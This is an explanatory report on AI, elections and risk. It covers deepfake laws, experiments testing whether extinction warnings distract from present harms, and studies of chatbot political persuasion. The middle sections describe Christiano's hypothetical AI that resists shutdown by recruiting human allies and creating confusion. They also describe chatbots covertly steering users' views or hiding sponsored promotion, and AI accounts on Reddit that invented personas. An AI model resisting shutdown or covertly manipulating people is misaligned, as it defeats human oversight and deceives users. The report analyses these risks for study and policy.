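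Authorities quickly identified Steve Kramer, a political consultant, as the person behind the AI-voiced robocalls in New Hampshire in January 2024, and they pursued him under existing law. Within weeks of the calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on automated calls, which made most such calls illegal without the recipient's consent. It later fined Kramer $6 million, mainly for falsifying the caller ID. New Hampshire prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025, so he was penalized under telephone regulations but not under election law.

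Congress has acted where the victim is an identifiable person. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The House passed it 409 to 2. Bills against deceptive AI in federal elections also had sponsors from both parties, and a Senate committee approved several in 2024, but they did not become law in that Congress. A fake nude harms the person it depicts whether or not anyone believes it, but banning a fake speech requires legislators to decide which political falsehoods the state may suppress, and the parties distrust each other on that question.

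States have also passed laws on frontier AI. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers. New York adopted a similar law that December. The companies that signed a voluntary accord in Washington already had some binding duties under state law.

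The administration wants to remove many of these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so how far states can go on either concern depends on the courts and on whether Congress passes a national law that overrides theirs.

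## Whether warnings of catastrophe take attention from present harms

The White House Accord of September 2026 covered alignment and hacking by AI models but left out fake recordings and elections. Critics of the AI industry had complained about such omissions for years, arguing that talk of human extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. Their argument can mean that people who hear about catastrophe worry less about present harms, that lawmakers spend their limited time on the wrong problem, or that money and researchers go to the wrong problem. Each claim needs its own evidence, and researchers have run direct experiments only on the first.

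### What the critics claim

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept two days after Amodei's September essay, Lennard (2026) calls executives' warnings of catastrophe "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage AI has already done, whether or not the executives believe what they say. Lennard's main evidence is that the companies began talking about a danger beyond anyone's experience just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and campaigns to ban AI from classrooms were succeeding. Lennard adds that the people who profit from AI would probably also profit from investment in AI safety, though AI shares had fallen that week.

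*The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026), an essay in the newsletter Blood in the Machine, responds to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Merchant has long accused the industry of "doom marketing", or using warnings of catastrophe as advertising. AI systems have broken into other companies' computers and produced kill lists for the government, and in Merchant's view they did so because people programmed and directed them. People who fear that AI will act on its own may forget to ask who sold it and who put it to use.

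Other critics stress money and regulation. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, argues that a technology able to destroy everyone also appears to deserve a massive share of society's resources. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026), which first appeared in Africa Is a Country, argues that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender had already criticized AI research in Scientific American in 2023, writing that too many publications come from company laboratories or from academic groups with disproportionate industry funding, and that policy needs better science.

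Merchant's essay also contains evidence against the charge. It begins with people who rarely talk about AI asking Merchant whether it will kill everyone. Merchant answers by telling them about surveillance, job losses and corporate power, so their fear of extinction leads them to hear about present harms. Merchant thinks this fear may help the movement against big technology companies, and that Coxon's warning spread partly because people already disliked how those companies behaved.

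*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 analysis, lists three supposed effects of talk about extinction: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, and it lets companies steer discussion towards the future. One reply is that ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the fear. Companies also show strong concern about immediate harms, since these can damage their brands. Even if all three effects are real, critics still have to show that these effects lead people to do less about present harms.

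### Three experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public worry in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part in more than one. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second that May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

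Hoes and Gilardi showed one group five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five items about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

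Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question confused a harm's probability with its seriousness, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions. The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk. The adjusted p-value allows for the large number of comparisons, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

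| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect on rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
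| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Headlines about extinction made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Ratings of immediate harm mostly rose too, whereas distraction would have lowered them. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm were increases, including the only statistically significant one. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the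 impact of the two about equally.

Only one of the seven estimates is negative, and it is the largest in magnitude. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, where a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. However, the third experiment had no British participants, so the earlier fall could still have come from the British half of the second experiment's sample.

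Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, saying that Hoes had checked the claim of distraction and that it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

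The experiments measured the short-term views of two publics. Participants read five short items and answered questions, whereas real audiences hear such warnings for years. Participants could also rate both dangers as serious, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story off it. The control group read nothing, so the design could not capture that kind of displacement. The experiments also grouped bias, job losses and misinformation as "immediate harms", and concern about elections may have changed differently from concern about the rest. Nobody in early 2024 had read about AI agents escaping from their test environments, so warnings might have a stronger effect now.

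Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which campaign messages would best move them to act, for instance by signing a petition or writing to a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

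If extinction is such a weak message, it probably isn't crowding out people's other concerns. But the method only ranks messages against each other, so even the last-placed theme may have influenced some people. Misinformation was not among the six themes, so the test doesn't show how a warning about fake election news would have done.

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the test because they want stronger rules against catastrophic risks, including loss of control. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because they think public anger about everyday harms will also lead to rules against the larger ones. This is nearly the reverse of what Lennard describes, because people who fear catastrophe want to talk about present harms to prevent it.

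### What lawmakers and funders did

Governments can change course even when public worry stays constant, because a few officials, advisers and companies can set the agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the Zurich experiments, which do not settle whether warnings of catastrophe affect agenda-setting, funding, expertise or regulatory attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Researchers cannot randomly assign extinction warnings to parliaments, so the evidence has to come from what lawmakers did after such warnings.

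American policymakers kept working on present harms after the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI received worldwide coverage. That September, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and election interference, and President Biden's executive order of October dealt with fraud, bias, privacy and lost jobs. Many more states adopted rules on election deepfakes over the next two years. Some of this might have happened faster without the talk of extinction, but if the warnings had been a strong distraction, work on present harms should have visibly slowed.

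The Trump administration told its standards agency to drop misinformation from the agency's risk framework. Conservative objections to censorship explain this better than fear of extinction from AI does, since the president was still dismissing that fear as a hoax a year later.

Agreements with companies and between governments support the charge better. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtable discussions about risks concerned catastrophic dangers, and one covered threats to democracy and rights together. The organisers thought existing international processes were better suited to misinformation and bias. In 2026 the White House negotiated its accord with companies whose leaders had just spent weeks warning about loss of control, and the text addressed that risk. Lennard's account would explain this, but so would the administration's hostility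 to any policy on misinformation, and the accord alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations. In the week after Amodei's essay, however, the House planned to vote on electricity costs, one of the present harms that critics fear people will forget, rather than on the antitrust bill that the companies wanted.

Funding records partly test the claim about money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so the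 increases in August may reflect earlier priorities. Still, these records show no sign that donors were abandoning such work. But the two groups mostly study bias and labour, and research on elections and disinformation may have fared worse.

Hanna and Bender's complaint about research would still apply if nobody warned of extinction, because companies fund a large share of AI research and so influence which questions scientists study. Concern about information harms also remains common among specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. "Loss of consensus reality" tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. Experts' worries are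 only loosely connected to what they are paid to study, so this is weak evidence of where research effort goes. It does suggest that years of extinction warnings have not stopped them worrying about the information environment.

There is little evidence that ordinary people who hear warnings about human extinction stop caring about deepfakes. The charge that such warnings distract from present harms is therefore strongest in settings where companies help set the agenda.

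### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

Catastrophe and present harms compete for attention only if they are separate problems. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did damage at the time and were also evidence about how well AI can be controlled in the future. Security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argued that incidents already on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic, and someone who fears extinction could support the same oversight.

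The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects present harms to existential risk more generally by distinguishing "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, such as a superhuman system seizing power. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust reinforce each other and gradually weaken society. A shock that society would once have survived then causes an irreversible collapse. Hoes and Gilardi cite this work to support the point that existential and immediate risks need not exclude each other.

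Harms accumulate in this way only if society fails to repair them fast enough. Suppose AI adds *h* units of damage to public trust each year, and journalists, courts and teachers repair a fixed share *r* of the existing damage. Damage stops growing when repairs match new harm, at *h*/*r* units. With 10 new units a year and a repair rate of 20%, it levels off at 50 units. If the repair rate falls to 5%, it levels off at 200. So a steady flow of fakes does not by itself lead to collapse, and a society could live for a long time with a damaged but stable information environment.

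Damage could lower the repair rate. This is more plausible for information than for many other harms, because those who correct a falsehood need the public to believe them. When the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly appeared in Ireland, the national broadcaster and the newspapers exposed it, and Connolly won easily. In Slovakia, few people trusted their government, so an official denial was much less credible. If each unanswered fake makes the next denial less credible, damage could keep growing instead of levelling off as it does in the simple calculation. However, the Slovak distrust existed before the deepfake, and neither case shows AI causing such self-reinforcing damage.

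Showing that the damage would be irreversible is even harder. Eastern Europe lived with censored news for four decades and then rebuilt a free press, so even severe and lasting damage can be reversible. Accumulative risk counts as existential only if something prevents such a recovery, perhaps a simultaneous economic or political collapse.

Kasirzadeh's argument also does not depend on loss of control. Every AI system could obey its user while the users together wreck the institutions they depend on. A government that accepts the argument has a reason to treat election fakes as part of an existential risk, even if it dismisses the idea that AI will rebel.

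### Confusion about who is to blame

Paul Christiano directly connects the information environment to loss of control. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, listed for three consecutive evenings in Toronto (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

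A few days later, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he saw a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development. This is an estimate of what AI might be able to do, and a system that could overthrow a government might never try. Both this estimate and his earlier statement are one expert's judgement.

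Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano, in the second lecture, imagined a government taking dramatic steps to shut down an AI system. The system could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting goals against each other and "create confusion about what is happening". Ordinary people would not know whether AI had caused the trouble, or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI. Officials who needed public support to act might then hesitate or fail.

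Loss of control is a hypothetical scenario, and a degraded information environment would make it more likely only if several things were true. A dangerous system would already have to exist, since fake news does not misalign a model. Public confusion would matter when people tried to stop the system.

Public confusion makes the system harder to stop only if stopping it depends on the public. If an engineer can cut the power to one building, voters' beliefs make no difference. They matter if a shutdown would interrupt services that millions of people use, in several countries and for weeks, while companies fight the order in court, because politicians would then have to justify a large and visible disruption. Christiano told the audience that "our brakes" may already be inadequate and that developers should slow down now, before training larger models, until they have the means to slow down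 later. Better means of stopping a system quickly would also make public confusion less dangerous.

Then the confusion has to help the AI. A system that is already running benefits from delay, so it doesn't need anyone to believe its version of events, as long as people can't agree on another. The evidence against it would largely consist of server logs, messages and recordings, which an ally of the system, or a company with something to hide, can dismiss as fabricated, another case of the "liar's dividend". But confusion could also hurt the AI, because a public that distrusts everything will distrust the AI's messages too, and frightened people might support a shutdown sooner.

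The last condition, that fakes and distrust add to the confusion that would exist without them, is the most doubtful. In September 2026, people disagreed about who was to blame for the AI agents' break-ins, though deepfakes played no part in the dispute. Merchant blamed the companies, Coxon blamed a race that no single company could leave, and Lennard suspected that the whole discussion was convenient for the executives. These are sincere disagreements about responsibility, and some of the people who cried "corporate abuse" in Christiano's emergency might be right. Removing every fake from the internet would not settle these disagreements. Investigators whom both sides trust, with access to the systems involved, could do more. At present the public often learns of such incidents from the companies themselves, which is a weak basis for agreement in a crisis.

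A slower link is through ordinary politics, since voters who can't distinguish real incidents from invented ones may not support rules that would have caught a dangerous system early. But this assumes that well-informed voters would have demanded those rules and that falsehoods mostly make people complacent, though falsehoods could just as easily exaggerate the danger. It also assumes that voters have much influence over AI policy. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions tend to decide policy on subjects the public ranks low, and the public ranked AI low in their surveys.

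Christiano's suggestion that an AI could recruit allies is different again, because the system would need to win over a few particular people, such as a technician with the right password or an official who can delay an order. A sufficiently persuasive system could do this even in a country with excellent newspapers and a calm, well-informed public.

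## Experiments on how far AI changes political opinions

An AI system needs to be persuasive both to recruit human allies and to win votes for a candidate. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on more than 100,000 people, and the results depend heavily on how the conversation starts. People who agree to discuss politics with a chatbot often change their views substantially, at least temporarily, but an everyday assistant that quietly argues against its user's opinion hardly changes it.

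### AI against trained persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI models, ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters persuade people. They recruited 6,923 people through Prolific to be persuaded. In the first three of the four experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The effects below are relative to a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

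| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. To prepare for the coached round, they practised against the AI and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

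The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. So special insight into the listener isn't needed to explain the result, and a person who could write as much well-informed text as quickly might do just as well.

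In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The sums were tiny, and nobody knows whether the AI would have as large an advantage when asking for monthly pledges.

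When the researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore gain far more from using a chatbot in the last week before a vote than months earlier.

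### Many facts, some of them false

An earlier study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had identified information as the main factor in AI persuasion. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average, and compared their opinions with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 points for models told to supply facts and evidence. In one of the three experiments, the researchers followed up after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

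Tailoring arguments to individuals, the technique many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points. Extra training for persuasiveness mattered more. It raised a publicly downloadable small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of the time. Safeguards at the big companies therefore can't keep this ability from a determined campaign or government.

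The same researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to fill its argument with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This is probably because a model runs out of true facts when it has to keep producing more. In the most persuasive set-ups, which moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive than before. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

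Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

Chatbots also shifted voters' views of candidates during real campaigns. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with a bot that backed one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and the conversations lasted about six minutes. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in earlier elections, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Smithsonian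 magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the pro-Trump bot moved Harris supporters by a little over two points, and that the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten. The American shifts may have been smaller because most Americans already knew a lot about Donald Trump. About a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of the paper by the media scholar Fabio Giglietto.

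Accuracy was again uneven, with the bots making more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai wrote that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". Fact-checking would catch only part of the problem, since accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as Rand points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

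Developers have some control over how far their models change people's opinions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Belief rose substantially when the model was told to argue for the theory and fell when it was told to argue against it. Models promoting a theory were much less persuasive when instructed to use only accurate information, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. However, anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately can leave out the accuracy instruction.

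### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, people had a conversation that researchers had designed to change their minds. A company or government trying to influence users of a general assistant would more likely do it quietly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

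Eight weeks of covert steering moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force anyone into such a conversation. Chatting without steering seems to have even less effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for a side changed participants' opinions, but informational conversations had no detectable effect.

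Hidden steering can still work when people care less about the outcome. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which one in five products was secretly sponsored. Shoppers who used a search page chose a sponsored product 22.4% of the time, hardly above chance. The share was 40.7% among shoppers who used a chatbot that promoted those products and concealed its intent. Shoppers usually have no attachment to a brand and decide once, whereas a voter may have held the same view on taxes for twenty years. If this explains why the results differ, covert steering should be most effective on obscure candidates and referendum questions that voters first hear about during the campaign. Velez and colleagues tested only one economic policy, so their result doesn't show whether this is true.

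### From a shift in opinion to votes

Even if a chatbot shifts opinions by 10 or 20 points, its effect on an election depends on how many people talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured both the shift and people's willingness to talk. They first had Americans chat with a bot that argued for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. Support was about 13 percentage points higher than among people who had watched an unrelated video, and about 5 points of that difference remained five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher was equally persuasive. They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (0.88%) wrote at least two messages.

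These figures can be applied to a very close election. In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. Suppose a campaign for the losing side had run the same advertisement there five weeks before Election Day.

| Step | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 2020 turnout | 5,000,000 |
| See the advertisement | Half | 2,500,000 |
| Talk to the chatbot | 0.88% | 22,100 |
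| Change their minds at once | 13 in 100 | 2,900 |
| Still persuaded on polling day | 5/13 of those | 1,100 |
| Change in the margin | Each one leaves the winner for the loser | 2,200 |

The campaign closes less than a fifth of the gap. To win, it would need 4.7% of those who saw the advertisement to talk.

Most of the assumptions raise the estimate of the chatbot's effect. The calculation treats agreement with a policy as if it were a vote for a candidate, although people change their minds about policies more easily. It assumes that people who respond to an advertisement are as open to persuasion as paid survey participants, and that the opposing campaign does not reply. It also assumes that every convert would otherwise have voted for Biden, though some would have voted for Trump anyway or stayed at home. However, a campaign could increase the effect by advertising closer to polling day,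 so that less of it faded, or by approaching the same people repeatedly. In a similar estimate for the whole country, Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, spread over fifty states.

The calculation changes if voters already use the chatbot. Suppose half of Georgia's voters use one and a single company supplies half of those users, or 1.25 million people. The company covertly steers the half who favour the candidate it opposes, or 625,000 people. If this has the 1-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured, 6,250 of them switch, the margin changes by 12,500 votes, and the other candidate wins by a few hundred.

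This calculation is not a forecast. Velez and colleagues split 3,160 people between three groups, too few to distinguish easily between a 1-point effect and none. The effect they measured also concerned a policy, whereas the calculation is about votes. And the company would have to keep the steering secret for eight weeks while more than half a million people had transcripts of it. But although the covert assistant has only a fifth of the lasting effect per person of the campaign's chatbot, it wins nearly six times as many votes because it reaches 28 times as many people. The number of people a system can reach therefore deserves at least as much attention as its persuasiveness.

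### Why the laboratory may mislead

Chen and colleagues paid their Prolific participants, made them watch the videos and told them to watch carefully. To estimate how much these conditions matter, they asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to YouTube. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, drew on 49 field experiments and also points to small effects in real campaigns.

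This discount also casts doubt on a well-known finding that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than video. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video. To be cautious, they used the lowest expert estimate for video, 1%, and did not discount the chatbot's effect. With the median estimate of 14%, video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

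Telling people that a chatbot is biased or is trying to persuade them can reduce the effect further. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss one of their economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. Those who first read a short message calling the chatbot biased against their party changed their views less. A politician can easily spread such a message, whether or not it is true. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British experiment across 60 policy issues, found that a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions also made it less persuasive. However, disclosure may not work for every subject. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by roughly 12 points, and telling people in advance that the AI would try to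 persuade them made no detectable difference. Perhaps people resist advocacy on a contested policy but are willing to hear evidence about a supposed conspiracy.

A rival campaign can also use a chatbot. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots could shift opinions in either direction, so two equally persuasive chatbots with equal reach would cancel out much of each other's effect. The campaign with better access to voters would still have an advantage.

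In other ways, the experiments may understate the effect. Most measure the effect of a single conversation, while people talk to assistants every day. However, nobody has shown that the effect of open persuasion accumulates over repeated conversations, and the eight-week trial is some evidence that the effect of covert persuasion doesn't. Models have also improved. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

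People may also resist persuasion less when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were more persuaded.

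People's trust in their personal assistants is a stronger reason to doubt the reassuring reading of the eight-week trial. Chatbots cannot force people into persuasive conversations, but people start these conversations themselves. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users look for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). McQue also reports that chatbots recommended candidates to voters before the 2026 midterms. If an assistant takes a side, a voter who asks it whom to choose is closer to the group that moved by 21 points than to the group that moved by 1.

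Changed opinions may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions and giving money. But the conversations that changed attitudes most weren't reliably the ones that led people to act, and the fact-heavy style was less effective at getting people to act. Turnout can decide an election, but almost none of these experiments measured it.

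### Harms that persuasion studies miss

Persuasion experiments measure movement towards a particular claim, so they record no effect when someone comes to distrust all news. In a British study of 2,005 people, *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed participants a deepfake of Barack Obama. It deceived few of them but left many unsure whether it was real, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. This fits the worry behind the liar's dividend, though one video in one survey can't show how far the effect goes. Persuasion experiments also aren't designed to measure the effects of factual mistakes. McQue found chatbots giving wrong information about how to vote, which could cause someone to lose their vote without changing their opinions.

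Automated accounts can work without a good argument, by making an opinion look popular. Tadepalli (2026) recounts in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts posting against export controls and in favor of letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that a slogan from an unknown account ever changed anyone's mind. That may be right, but the posts still mislead any legislator or journalist who mistakes them for public opinion. Fake popularity can also push a candidate into many more people's feeds, which Romanian officials alleged had happened in the 2024 presidential election before a court annulled the vote.

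Limited evidence suggests that AI accounts can persuade people who have not signed up for an experiment. In 2025 the moderators of Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been running AI accounts there for months without telling users. Some accounts invented personal histories, and one posed as a rape survivor. The researchers' draft reported that the accounts changed minds three to six times as often as human commenters. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, so other scholars never reviewed the result. It also may not apply elsewhere, because people visit that forum to have their views challenged.

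Chatbots can repeat planted material to their users. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia. Someone who would ignore a stranger's post may believe the same claim when a search tool presents it as an answer.

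Estimates differ on how often chatbots repeat false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots did so in about a third of its tests. A study published that summer in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found such claims in only 5% of answers, mostly on subjects about which reliable outlets had published little. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap, since NewsGuard asked about falsehoods it knew the network had spread. Even the lower rate would be a concern during a campaign, because chatbots would find no reliable reports in the first hours after a fabricated scandal.

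### Are the fears overblown?

*Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), by the Oxford researcher Felix Simon with Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, argues that fears about generative AI's impact on misinformation are overblown. False content was already plentiful and cheap to produce before AI, and most people saw little of it. Those who saw a lot tended to seek it out because it suited views they already held. They concluded that more supply would not create more demand, and that better fakes would add little because crude ones already served the purpose.

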